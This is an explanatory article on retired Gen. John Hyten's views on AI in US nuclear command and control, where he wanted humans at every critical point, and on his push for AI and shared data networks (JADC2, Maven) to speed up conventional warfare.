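# Gen. John Hyten on AI, Military Command and Human Control of Nuclear Weapons

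## Hyten's career and the nuclear command system he ran

John E. Hyten is a retired US Air Force general. From 2016 to 2019 he led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates US nuclear forces, and from November 2019 to November 2021 he was Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military. He is relevant to the debate about military AI because he wanted AI and shared data to speed up conventional war, but wanted people at every critical point of the nuclear system.

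Hyten trained as an engineer, and by the time he took over STRATCOM he knew sensors, software and contracts at least as well as he knew bombers and missile silos. He earned a degree in engineering and applied sciences at Harvard in 1981 on an Air Force scholarship, and planned to serve four years in return. His first jobs were in software and procurement, at an automated systems office in Alabama and then at a space defence office in Los Angeles, where he ran the software development branch and later the engineering and acquisition division. He worked on anti-satellite weapons, commanded satellite units, directed space acquisition (the buying of satellites and rockets) at the Pentagon, and led Air Force Space Command from 2014 to 2016.

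The vice chairmanship suited that background. Michael O'Hanlon, who interviewed Hyten for the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2021), described the vice chairman as "in some ways the chief uniform technologist" of the Defense Department. The vice chairman also chairs the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which sets requirements for joint military capabilities. Hyten used the council to press the services towards shared command networks.

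In June 2022, after retiring, Hyten became a strategic adviser to Blue Origin, the rocket company, and joined the advisory board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses and the US military. In March 2023 he became special adviser to C3.ai's chief executive, Thomas Siebel. He therefore has a commercial interest in military AI, which is relevant to anything he has said about the subject since retiring, but not to what he said in uniform.

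He also served on the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel of twelve that reported in October 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on STRATCOM, the commission argued that the country would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China.

### From a missile launch to a president's order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the patchwork of sensors, links, centres and procedures that warn of attack and carry a president's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It also cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034.

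Much of the work happens before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into narrower instructions, and planners then choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this process and the launch sequence in detail, drawing on interviews with Robert Kehler, an earlier STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official. The planning produces a short menu of strike options, the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. STRATCOM's planners keep it current, for instance by removing Russian missile silos from the target list if Russia dismantles them under a treaty.

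If a country launches ballistic missiles, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado), STRATCOM's operations centre near Omaha, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Software already does part of this. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning programs that apply fixed rules to sensor data to identify a launch and its trajectory, then send the result to human operators for validation.

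Those operators, at NORAD and STRATCOM, judge how far to trust the warning. They want a second source that works on a different physical principle, such as ground radar to back up the infrared. The military calls this "dual phenomenology." The radars reach about 3,000 miles and could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. Even then, Weaver told Knight-Boyle, "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

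If the warning holds up, the teams report to their commanders and a telephone conference begins. Kehler said that increasingly senior people join the call until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would probably skip the intermediate stages and get the president on the line immediately.

The president then hears an assessment of the attack and an explanation of the options. Both Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service (2024) say the STRATCOM commander explains the options. A military aide is always nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds the black book and communications equipment. The president can pick a prepared option, ask STRATCOM to build a new one if there is time, or wait.

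That choice belongs to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service states in its primer on launch authority that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

In the worst case, analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast takes perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the conference and the mechanics of launching take up part of that time. The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from the US land-based missiles, because an enemy can destroy them in their silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president who waits can still retaliate. A president who orders a first strike in a slower crisis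 does not face the same time limit.

To give an order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves the president's identity and does not arm any weapons. The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take one minute. Crews in the field open safes, compare the authentication codes with their own sealed cards, and prepare to fire. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either type once launched.

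Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. In the last step of a launch, any two crews can fire all 50 by turning their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. This arrangement guards well against a rogue crew or an accident, but it gives the officers almost no power to stop an order that has come through properly.

This sequence helps explain two terms used throughout the debate about military AI. With a *human in the loop*, a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it, as with a missile that stays in its silo until two crews turn their keys. With a *human on the loop*, a system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor halts it.

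Both phrases apply to a particular action, so "the nuclear system has a human in the loop" is vague unless the speaker names the action. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, published a year after Hyten retired, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that promise beyond the launch to the warning and advice a president receives, and software is already used for warning.

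### What the STRATCOM commander can do

Hyten had a role in nearly every stage of this sequence except the decision. His planners maintained the options, his operations centre received the warning, and he could help wake the president and would probably have explained the choices. His forces would have carried out whatever the president chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on nuclear command reports him as saying at his confirmation hearing in September 2016 that his job was to give advice and that the authority to order a launch lay with the president.

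Hyten was in the chain of command as well as an adviser. When an audience asked who should command some proposed new weapons, Hyten (2018), in *Nuclear Posture Review Discussion at National Defense University*, explained that command of the nuclear submarines ran through STRATCOM: "It's all through me." An order to them would go from the president to him to the force. By contrast, General Mark Milley later told Congress that, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command for a launch.

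Public accounts differ slightly on how the president's order is carried out. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon centre encodes the order and broadcasts it to the crews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM prepares the weapons. In neither account does the order require a code or vote from the STRATCOM commander, so he is not a human in the loop for the president's decision in the strict sense of the term.

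The STRATCOM commander has a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, which Hyten publicly accepted in 2017. The commander also knows more about an order than the launch officers underground, who know almost nothing about why it has come and so cannot judge whether it is lawful. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the people at the command centre that takes the president's call, and probably the STRATCOM commander, could make that judgement. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

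US bombers have not been on permanent alert since the early 1990s, but Hyten told the same university audience that he could put them back on alert with a single phone call. Earlier in the session he had said that the president decided whether to raise their alert level, on advice from the defence secretary and himself. The two remarks are consistent if Hyten's call would carry out the president's decision, though he did not say so explicitly.

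### Rebuilding the system

Hyten was responsible for nuclear operations but did not at first control the development of the network they depended on. SpaceNews reported in 2018 that no single chain of command covered NC3. Officials also warned that the technology was out of date and that nobody had a clear plan to modernise it. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis ordered a review, which led to STRATCOM's commander being put in charge. Sources differ on who made the appointment. A STRATCOM spokeswoman told SpaceNews that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had made it, while Hyten, according to Inside Defense, credited Mattis, as does the Congressional Research Service.

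Hyten said at a press roundtable in August that the reform would give his command operations, requirements, and systems engineering and integration, and would give the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment budget and acquisition (U.S. Strategic Command, 2018). He had wanted this division. "I'm not an acquisition person," he told the reporters. He had previously been a director of space acquisition, but he was talking about the job of a combatant commander.

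Even when someone else controls the money, the person who writes the requirements has a great deal of say over what gets built. Hyten gave an example from nuclear weapons programmes, with made-up numbers. Suppose the military asks for a weapon accurate to 5,000 metres, and the contractor replies that 6,000 would save a year and $300 million. If the looser figure still did the military job, Hyten would accept immediately. He said operators and developers had bargained like this when he was a young officer, and he wanted the practice back.

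The same power matters for AI because a requirement can state which steps a machine may complete by itself and where it must stop for a person. After 2018, STRATCOM was responsible for writing such requirements for NC3, and in April 2019 it opened a dedicated office for the work. U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM announces initial operational capability of NC3 Enterprise Center* described the task as developing an architecture that would serve the country for decades.

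Hyten often complained about slow modernisation, but he saw an advantage in the old equipment he had inherited. In the February 2018 speech he called cyber security "one of the only good things" about the existing system. Its designers had started in the 1950s, when there was almost no cyber threat, and its age now protected it. New missiles and submarines would be harder to protect because they needed new connections. According to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2019 that he wanted a "nearly infinite" number of pathways for messages, so that an attacker could never work out which one carried the order.

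Hyten gave his fullest public account of the system at Brookings in September 2021, two months before he retired. He said that as STRATCOM commander he had looked "really, really hard" at the weaknesses of nuclear command and control, and had become very confident that it could survive any threat of that time and still communicate. This was partly because the system has a great deal of redundancy from thousands of miles of decades-old copper cable buried deep beneath five states. Half the time, he said, nobody even knows where the cable is. But 50-year-old material falls apart, and nobody is going to lay thousands of miles of copper again. The replacement, from around 2030, will be digital and will connect to the kinds of fibre-optic cables, satellites and computers full of commercial software that O'Hanlon had just listed as vulnerable. "That will create vulnerabilities if we're not smart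 about it," Hyten said. He was also watching China build new means of cutting American communications.

Hyten's confidence carries some weight because he had access to classified assessments that outsiders lack. But he had told O'Hanlon a few minutes earlier that no chairman or vice chairman would ever define a vulnerability in public, so he would not have told the audience if the system he had run was weak. His assurance also covered only the threats of his own time in command, which ended in 2019. His warning about the digital replacement is easier to check against other work. Knight-Boyle independently concludes that the old network was largely safe from cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet, and that modernisation removes that protection.

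The move to digital equipment also makes it much easier to bring in AI, because machine learning needs data that software can read, which analogue cables do not supply. Official policy barely addressed this while Hyten was in command. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly and referred only to new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. By 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human still in the loop, and that new digital engineering tools offered a way to bring machine learning into the nuclear architecture itself.

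## Why Hyten wanted people to make nuclear decisions

In April 2018, just after Hyten had sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs his operational requirements for the next NC3 system, a reporter asked him how AI would affect it. He said AI "can play an important part" and that anything nuclear "has to have people in place at critical points," according to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018). The reason he gave was that "there can be no mistakes and somebody has to check."

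Hyten added that humans had to be in the loop "in this case", which limits the rule to nuclear matters. His argument is about error. A launch cannot be undone, so catching one false warning in a whole career would justify a lot of delay. Hyten did not list the critical points, but he probably meant more than the launch itself, because he put people at the very first step when he described a missile alert in the same interview.

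### Checking whether a warning is real

Hyten received missile alerts far more often than most people would guess, because so many smaller rockets fly in the Middle East and elsewhere. He told Breaking Defense that his first thought each time was "is it valid?" He wanted to know whether the radars, satellites and other sensors were working properly. He said people sat at the radars and in the missile operations centres to ask, "Is everything working, and is it real?"

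The crews check their own equipment first because a faulty sensor can report a launch that never happened. They then check a second kind of sensor, since even working equipment can mislead them. The threat assessment follows these checks. In 2018 General Lori Robinson, the head of Northern Command, had to decide whether a missile endangered North America, while Hyten's staff worked out whether it endangered American or allied forces anywhere else.

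Defense Secretary Mattis saw this happen. He was visiting STRATCOM in September 2017 when North Korea launched a long-range missile, and he sat next to Hyten while the staff processed the event. Hyten told the story two months later at a conference in Canada, saying that he watched the missile take off, fly and come down (Halifax International Security Forum, *Nukes*, transcript, 2017).

At the same session, Paul Dewar, a former Canadian member of parliament, brought up Stanislav Petrov, whose case is probably the best historical support for Hyten's position. Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre in 1983 when the satellites reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the sensors. Dewar incorrectly told the audience that Petrov had refused an order to launch. Hyten answered the part of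 the question about emergency communications with Russia but did not discuss Petrov.

Hyten was open to using newer computing to certify nuclear weapons, as long as the checks remained at least as strict. In August 2020, by then vice chairman, he discussed the slow certification process with Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The process dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and he said its structure ensured that "we will never make a mistake." He still wanted a fresh look at it because computing had advanced since then and might allow faster certification (Heinrichs, 2020, *General John E. Hyten on Progress and Challenges*).

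### The decision to start a war

Hyten gave a fuller answer on nuclear AI at Harvard in November 2018. A student worried that the United States or an adversary might build an autonomous nuclear response, and asked whether a human would always make that decision. Hyten said AI could help in the nuclear mission but could never "pull the trigger." A human had to do that, "based on everything that he or she sees, feels, understands," and no machine ever could, "even with full AI capabilities." U.S. Strategic Command's *John F. Kennedy, Jr. Forum* (2018) contains the full exchange.

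He said he had faced the same question in Canada the year before, on stage with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. He called it one of his most intimidating moments as a speaker. This was probably at the Halifax forum too, since National Observer's *Tap young talent on looming security issues, Google executive urges* (2017) reports that Schmidt spoke about AI there on 18 November, the day of Hyten's nuclear panel.

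At Harvard, Hyten made a different argument from the one he gave Breaking Defense. He told the students that responsibility for starting a nuclear war lay solely with the commander in chief. If people were in the loop only to catch mistakes, the case for keeping them there would weaken as machines made fewer mistakes, and a second machine might eventually do the checking better. Hyten's phrase about "full AI capabilities" rules out replacing people on those grounds. He didn't explain why a very capable machine couldn't share the responsibility, but the obvious reading is that somebody has to answer for the decision and a machine can't.

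Hyten had described how his staff felt about nuclear war in a December 2017 interview with Bennie Davis of *Airman* magazine. STRATCOM has to run exercises that go all the way through a nuclear war, and he said the staff was "deflated" at the end of each one, although they were very good at it. Davis's article, *The State of U.S. Strategic Command*, also quotes him as saying that destruction on this scale would give any rational human being pause. Hyten never connected these remarks to AI, but they suggest one thing he might have found lacking in a machine, which could carry out the plan just as well without the reluctance.

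In his Harvard answer, Hyten said AI can "never be involved with the fundamental decision of starting a war." Taken literally, this would keep AI out of most of NC3, since warning data and military advice are both involved in that decision, yet he had just said AI could help there. He probably meant that AI must not make the decision itself. General Anthony Cotton, a later STRATCOM commander, said something similar in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to a similar position in 2024. That position leaves open how far software may shape what a president sees before deciding.

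Hyten said that only a mass attack from Russia would leave a president with just a few minutes to decide. In every other scenario, the president could wait, call a commander in the region and find out what was going on. He said this earlier in the evening, when the moderator asked how anyone could make such a complex decision in 20 or 30 minutes, but it also addresses the usual argument for automating a nuclear response, which is that people are too slow. He described a classified exercise in which Ashton Carter, Mattis's predecessor, played himself as defense secretary. Hyten had listened to the tape several times and counted at least ten occasions when Carter told the president, "you don't have to make a decision right now."

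If Hyten was right, a machine's speed adds little in most nuclear crises, and keeping people in charge sacrifices little. The exception is a mass Russian attack, where automation would be most tempting. Hyten's answer was to rehearse for that attack, which he said his command did "very, very frequently."

### "Mr. President, it's illegal"

Hyten made his best-known remarks on nuclear decisions at the Halifax panel. Four days earlier, Robert Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, had told the Senate that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. The moderator, Steve Clemons of *The Atlantic*, asked Hyten whether he had thought about having that conversation with a president.

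Hyten said that "if you execute an unlawful order you will go to jail," and that this rule covered nuclear weapons as well as small arms. "We're not stupid people," he said. He had trained in the law of armed conflict every year of his 36 years in the service. For 20 of those years, the training used the example of My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers massacred hundreds of civilians in 1968. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder despite his defense that he had been following orders.

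Hyten then described how the conversation would go. He would give the president advice, and the president would tell him what to do. When Hyten raised the possibility of an illegal order, Clemons interjected, "You say no." Hyten gave a softer answer, saying he would respond, "Mr. President, it's illegal." The president would then ask what would be legal, and STRATCOM would come up with a mix of other options. Hyten said the process was "not that complicated."

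According to an attendee's account, Control Risks' *Over nukes and lobster a world takes shape*, headlines around the world within the hour presented the remark as a nuclear commander's promise to resist Donald Trump. The headlines overstated it, because the president cooperates in the scene Hyten described. The Los Angeles Times also reported that Hyten had discussed the scenario with Trump, but in the transcript he says only that "we talk about it," and he could have meant his own staff.

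The legal principles Hyten named were necessity, distinction, proportionality and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering. He didn't say how they would apply to a nuclear strike. The Halifax remark led Keith Patton, a Navy commander studying at the Naval War College, to address that question the following spring in a paper with a title borrowed from *Dr. Strangelove*.

Military necessity permits whatever force is needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law forbids the method. No treaty that binds the United States forbids nuclear weapons as such, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that there was no general ban on them. The court also said that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Patton (2018) concludes in *Mr.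 President, You Can't Launch Nukes In Here* that necessity alone rarely rules out a nuclear strike.

The principle of distinction prohibits attacks on civilians, hospitals and other protected targets. Patton argues that a nuclear strike can comply, even though the blast reaches far beyond whatever it hits, because compliance depends on the choice of target. A navy may sink a warship that has a sick bay. By the same reasoning, a strike on buried artillery could be lawful even if a field hospital stood nearby, provided the artillery was the real objective and no better weapon was available.

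Proportionality then requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and this is the hardest step. Patton imagines a truck full of riflemen in a crowd of civilians. A large bomb would kill too many bystanders to justify the small military gain. If the truck carried a missile with a chemical or nuclear warhead, the same bomb might be lawful, because the missile could kill far more people. His hardest example is the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. Conventional attacks would eventually stop the artillery, but only after many civilians had died. Nuclear weapons would stop it much faster, but they would have to explode at ground level to destroy hardened positions, and ground bursts produce fallout. Planners would have to estimate how many people the fallout would kill, based on the winds and the number of weapons, and weigh those deaths against the lives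 saved in Seoul.

Patton's reading is permissive, and other lawyers would allow less, but it helps show what an illegal order might look like. Lawyers have already vetted the prepared options, so an illegal order would more likely be a vetted option used in the wrong circumstances, such as a strike meant to stop an imminent attack when no attack is imminent.

Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who testified beside Kehler, tried to define "imminent." His clear case was several missiles on launchpads, with good intelligence that the enemy meant to fire them at the United States. The less a situation resembles that, the more a first strike looks like a preventive war. Hyten wanted presidents to keep the option of striking first, and told Heinrichs that a promise never to do so would be bad policy because "we can't predict the future." A commander who holds that view and also promises to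 refuse illegal orders may have to judge how imminent an attack is.

Hyten expected himself to do much more than confirm a warning. He expected to know the purpose of the strike, decide whether the law allowed it, tell his superior if it didn't, and offer another option. He was talking about presidents in this exchange, not AI, so applying his remarks to AI is an inference. An officer who approved whatever appeared on a screen would meet the usual definition of a human in the loop while doing almost nothing Hyten expected of himself. People working with an AI system could do what he described only if they knew what its recommendation was based on and had the time and authority to reject it.

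### If the president insists

Hyten's account depends on the president asking the helpful question. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, runs a document project that reprints this part of the Halifax International Security Forum (2017) transcript with a critical commentary. According to the commentary, Hyten's answer has the same ambiguities as Kehler's testimony. The commentary also raises the questions of how often STRATCOM's leaders had discussed an unlawful order, in what context and how formally. It describes Hyten's irritation as surprisingly defensive, since he had been asked a simple question and the public can see almost nothing of the system.

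Hyten told Davis that the Joint Staff evaluated him and his staff on the nuclear mission once a year, and he told the Harvard audience that STRATCOM practised every day without the president. Both test whether the command can advise a president and carry out the order. He didn't mention on either occasion a rehearsal in which the president gives an illegal order and won't withdraw it.

Kehler had discussed that case in more detail. "Nothing happens automatically," he told senators at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). If he had doubts about an order, he would have said, "I have a question about this," and, "I am not ready to proceed." Senator Ron Johnson asked what happened next. "I do not know exactly," Kehler said, to laughter. When Senator Ben Cardin asked about a president who overruled his legal advisers,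 Kehler said the military would be in a very interesting constitutional situation.

Hyten and Kehler agree about the duty to refuse but differ about what follows. Kehler's answer is more convincing because he admits that nobody knows. A president who won't back down can also dismiss the commander, as Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Hyten may have sounded surer because he was still in command, and Kehler himself warned that conflicting signals could confuse or paralyze the crews. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, wrote that crews need complete confidence that someone above them has enforced the law at every stage.

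The time available matters as much as the president's temper. Kehler agreed that a president facing an imminent attack has almost absolute authority. He said that once warning showed an attack was under way, the commanders "were into a playbook" that lawyers had checked in advance. He could still imagine saying "Wait. Stop." with little time left, but most of the legal thinking would already have been done.

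Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University and the third witness, distinguished a strike the president initiates from a response to a reported attack. If an angry president wakes the military and demands a strike, he needs many people's cooperation, and they will ask why. If the military wakes the president with news of an attack, there are only minutes to decide, and Feaver thought the system would carry out whatever order the president gave. The refusal Hyten described at Halifax offers little protection in that second case. Much more depends on whether the crews at the radars and warning centres are right that the attack is real.

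## AI, shared data and speed in conventional war

Hyten thought the American military was too slow at almost everything outside the nuclear system. When he became vice chairman, his second priority, after helping his superiors succeed, was to speed up every process he touched. In August 2020 he told Heinrichs that, unlike in the warfare he had known for his whole career, "in the future there will be no lines on the battlefield."

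He meant the lines that commanders draw on maps to organise their forces. One marks the front edge of the battle, another is used to coordinate fire support, and others separate the areas where the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and allies operate. Hyten wanted to remove these lines so that any service could defend itself or strike deep into enemy territory with its own weapons.

The lines also help stop units from shooting at each other or wasting several weapons on one target. Without them, commanders need to know where every other unit is and what it is about to hit. Hyten's "key piece" was therefore a shared command network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). It had to include allies, because the United States usually fights alongside them and excluding them would lose the advantage.

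Secrecy made this difficult. A year later, Hyten said at the Brookings Institution that even the closest allies lacked free access to the American secret network, because so much of the material carried a label barring foreigners. He wanted to move the data into a "combat cloud", where each person's credentials would determine what they could see.

### From sensor to weapon

The Joint Warfighting Concept was the Pentagon's classified description of how the services should fight together against a major power. Hyten told O'Hanlon at Brookings that JADC2 was only about a quarter of the concept. The other three parts were joint fires, contested logistics and information advantage. Hyten called all four "orphans" because nobody had ever defined them for the services as a whole.

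Joint fires means combining the weapons of every service against an enemy. Contested logistics means supplying forces while the enemy attacks supply lines and bases. Hyten said the country had last faced such attacks both at home and abroad in the Second World War, according to Breaking Defense's *The Joint Warfighting Concept Failed, Until It Focused On Space And Cyber*. He described information advantage as the sum of the other three. He told the Pentagon's AI symposium in 2021 that AI would be key to achieving it, Defense Daily's *Hyten* reported.

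AI could help when an attack depends on more than one service. Suppose an Air Force jet detects a mobile missile launcher, and the weapon best placed to destroy it is on a Navy ship. In *Mission (Command) Complete*, McGiffin (2024) divides an attack into five steps: a sensor collects information, a communications link passes it on, a processor analyses it, somebody decides what to do, and a weapon carries out the decision. A tank crew can do all five inside one vehicle, but in the launcher example the steps are spread across two services whose equipment may not be able to exchange data directly. The Air Force has even had to fit U-2 spy planes with special radios so that two of its own fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, could communicate.

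Much of the delay comes from people copying information between systems. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how data reaches an operations centre from several systems on several screens. Analysts then enter it into another system by hand. The military calls this "swivel chair" analysis.

With shared data, software could pick the launcher out of the jet's images, check it against other sensors, and list the ships, aircraft and ground batteries within range. A commander would still choose among them, but would have the options much sooner. McGiffin expects AI to save time mainly in processing and communication. AI would not shorten the missile's flight, and it would shorten the decision only if the commander spent less time thinking or handed over part of the choice.

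There is some evidence that sharing data speeds up operations and planning. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing tools from a Pentagon experiment. In another experiment, the Pentagon's AI office joined two large data systems so that planners could see supply problems in a proposed operation immediately, instead of having to piece them together from documents and slides. But the tenfold figure doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. If the number of people checking targets stays the same, each target also gets less attention.

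### "One of the easier problems"

Hyten thought the Pentagon had bigger gaps in AI than its algorithms. At the AI symposium in September 2020, he named seven building blocks of AI: algorithms, data, software, computing, ethics, engagement with industry and international cooperation. He said algorithms were "actually one of the easier problems to solve" but were useless without the others. The Department of Defense's *Ethics Play Important Part in AI Development, Vice Chairman Says* (2020) describes the speech.

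His example was a California company that received military data in a format it had never seen. The company taught its software to read the data as is and delivered a working product within a couple of weeks, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. Hyten concluded that the Pentagon's mix of data formats was not necessarily a problem, but that its software development was. He suggested using small teams instead of having hundreds of people write code for one project. Defense News reported that, after visiting technology companies the following April, he complained that some of them delivered software every day while he had to fight to get it every four years.

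Hyten also gave his clearest known position on AI in conventional war in the symposium speech, though it is known only from a Pentagon reporter's paraphrase. In that account, he said that the nation's leaders, never AI, should decide whether to fight, and that if they choose war, the military should make full use of AI as a tool under human control.

The first half of the paraphrase matches what Hyten had told the Harvard students about starting a nuclear war. The second half is harder to interpret because human control could mean a human in the loop or a human on the loop. It does not show that Hyten wanted a person to approve each conventional attack, as he wanted at the critical points of the nuclear system.

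McGiffin expects machines to take over more of the decision as weapons get faster and engagement ranges grow. He also leaves open the question of where people must remain, which he calls an ethical issue beyond the scope of his article.

### The wargame of October 2020

Faster decisions are possible only while data keeps arriving. In October 2020 the Pentagon tested the first version of the Joint Warfighting Concept in a classified wargame, with a "red team" playing the enemy. A defence official told Defense One that one scenario involved a battle for Taiwan (*‘It Failed Miserably’*).

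Hyten described the result to a defence industry audience in July 2021: "Without overstating the issue, it failed miserably." The red team had studied American methods for 20 years and "just ran rings around us", because it knew in advance what the US side would do.

The planners had assumed that American forces would always have information everywhere, as they had since the 1991 Gulf War, but the US side lost access to its networks almost immediately. It had also grouped its ships, aircraft and other forces so they could support each other. That used to make them stronger, but now it made them easy targets for long-range and hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound).

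The Joint Chiefs rebuilt the concept around an idea they called "expanded maneuver". Forces would spread out to survive but still concentrate their fire. Hyten called this "virtual aggregation". A ship, a bomber and an Army battery hundreds of miles apart could hit the same enemy at once under a single command. The new version also put far more weight on protecting space and cyber systems, which carry the data. General Milley, the chairman, signed it in March 2021, and Hyten wanted the military to be ready to fight this way by 2030.

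Hyten also said that a unit whose network failed should carry on under "mission-type orders", which set out its task and the rules for using force, and act on the best information it had. It should then reconnect briefly to collect fresh data before going back to fighting.

This is a sensible answer, but it is in tension with the rest of the plan. Mission-type orders exist because commanders were once too far away to see what was happening and had to trust subordinates. McGiffin points out that AI and instant data remove much of that need, and he thinks the military will have to modify its tradition of delegation to get the full benefit of JADC2. But a unit that has lost its network depends on that tradition. Hyten told Heinrichs that American forces had practised delegation less than people might think during 20 years of fighting extremists. They could get even less practice if the network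 works well in peacetime.

Chris Dougherty, a defence analyst, thought the Pentagon had still not given up on information dominance. *Confronting Chaos* (2021), a summary of his article by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes it as a "zombie" idea that persists. Dougherty wanted the Pentagon to connect enough sensors to enough shooters, rather than "every sensor to every shooter", and to plan from the start for networks that fail. An earlier CNAS report (2021) argued that the United States might even gain from chaos, because China and Russia control their forces so centrally that they may cope with it less well.

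Hyten had already conceded part of this criticism when he admitted that the assumption of constant information was wrong. But in the same July speech he said the goal was to be "fully connected to a combat cloud" with all the information available anytime and anywhere, though he called the concept "aspirational". Dougherty's version still seems the better guide to what to build, because a force designed around partial connections loses less when some of them fail.

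Hyten told reporters in October 2021 that the rebuilt concept was "working pretty well" in further wargames, according to the Defense Writers Group's *General John E. Hyten* (2021). He gave no details, and outsiders cannot check the results of classified games.

### From directives to Maven

Hyten relied mainly on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), where he sat with the services' vice chiefs, to turn the concept into equipment. He said the law required the council to identify new joint capabilities. In practice, it had mostly reviewed what each service proposed.

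In July 2021 the council issued four directives binding on the services, one for each part of the concept. Hyten argued that this would save time. If the Army knew from the start what a new radio had to connect to, it would not have to keep going back to the council to ask "mother may I". He admitted that the services still spent the first six months "kind of fighting that process".

Hyten thought JADC2 had enough momentum to survive his retirement. It did, and in 2023 the Pentagon renamed it CJADC2, adding "combined" to emphasise allies. Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced in February 2024 that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" version.

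GAO was much less impressed in its April 2025 audit. It had spoken to all 11 combatant commands, which run American military operations, and officials at several could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. The Pentagon had defined 12 functions that such systems should perform but had no framework for guiding investments or measuring progress. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful, which was Dougherty's view in 2021.

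The auditors also found that excessive classification seriously hindered data sharing, and the officials they interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. This supports Hyten's claim that algorithms were one of the easier parts. GAO made three recommendations and lists all of them as still open.

Since then the Pentagon has increasingly built CJADC2 around a single product, the Maven Smart System, which combines thousands of data streams and uses AI to help staff analyse them. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it early on but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

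Every combatant command now uses Maven, and the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon planned to spend about $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget line that includes Maven, and asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) describe the aim as moving on from "fragmented deployments".

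It is less clear how well the commands are connected to each other. A Pentagon official did not directly answer when DefenseScoop asked in August about integration across them (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The same month, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule or cost information for its long-term battlefield network. The Army tentatively plans to give the new technology to all its units by fiscal 2032, two years after Hyten's target for the whole force. So the Pentagon has much of the software Hyten wanted but has not shown that it has the joint network.

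### Ten to fifteen years

The delays probably would not have surprised Hyten. He told the Defense Writers Group that whenever he asked how long a new capability would take, the answer was ten to fifteen years. People told him they needed two years each for experiments, requirements and the budget, then four years until the first units could use the capability and five more until it was fully in service. He thought his changes to the JROC might save two years.

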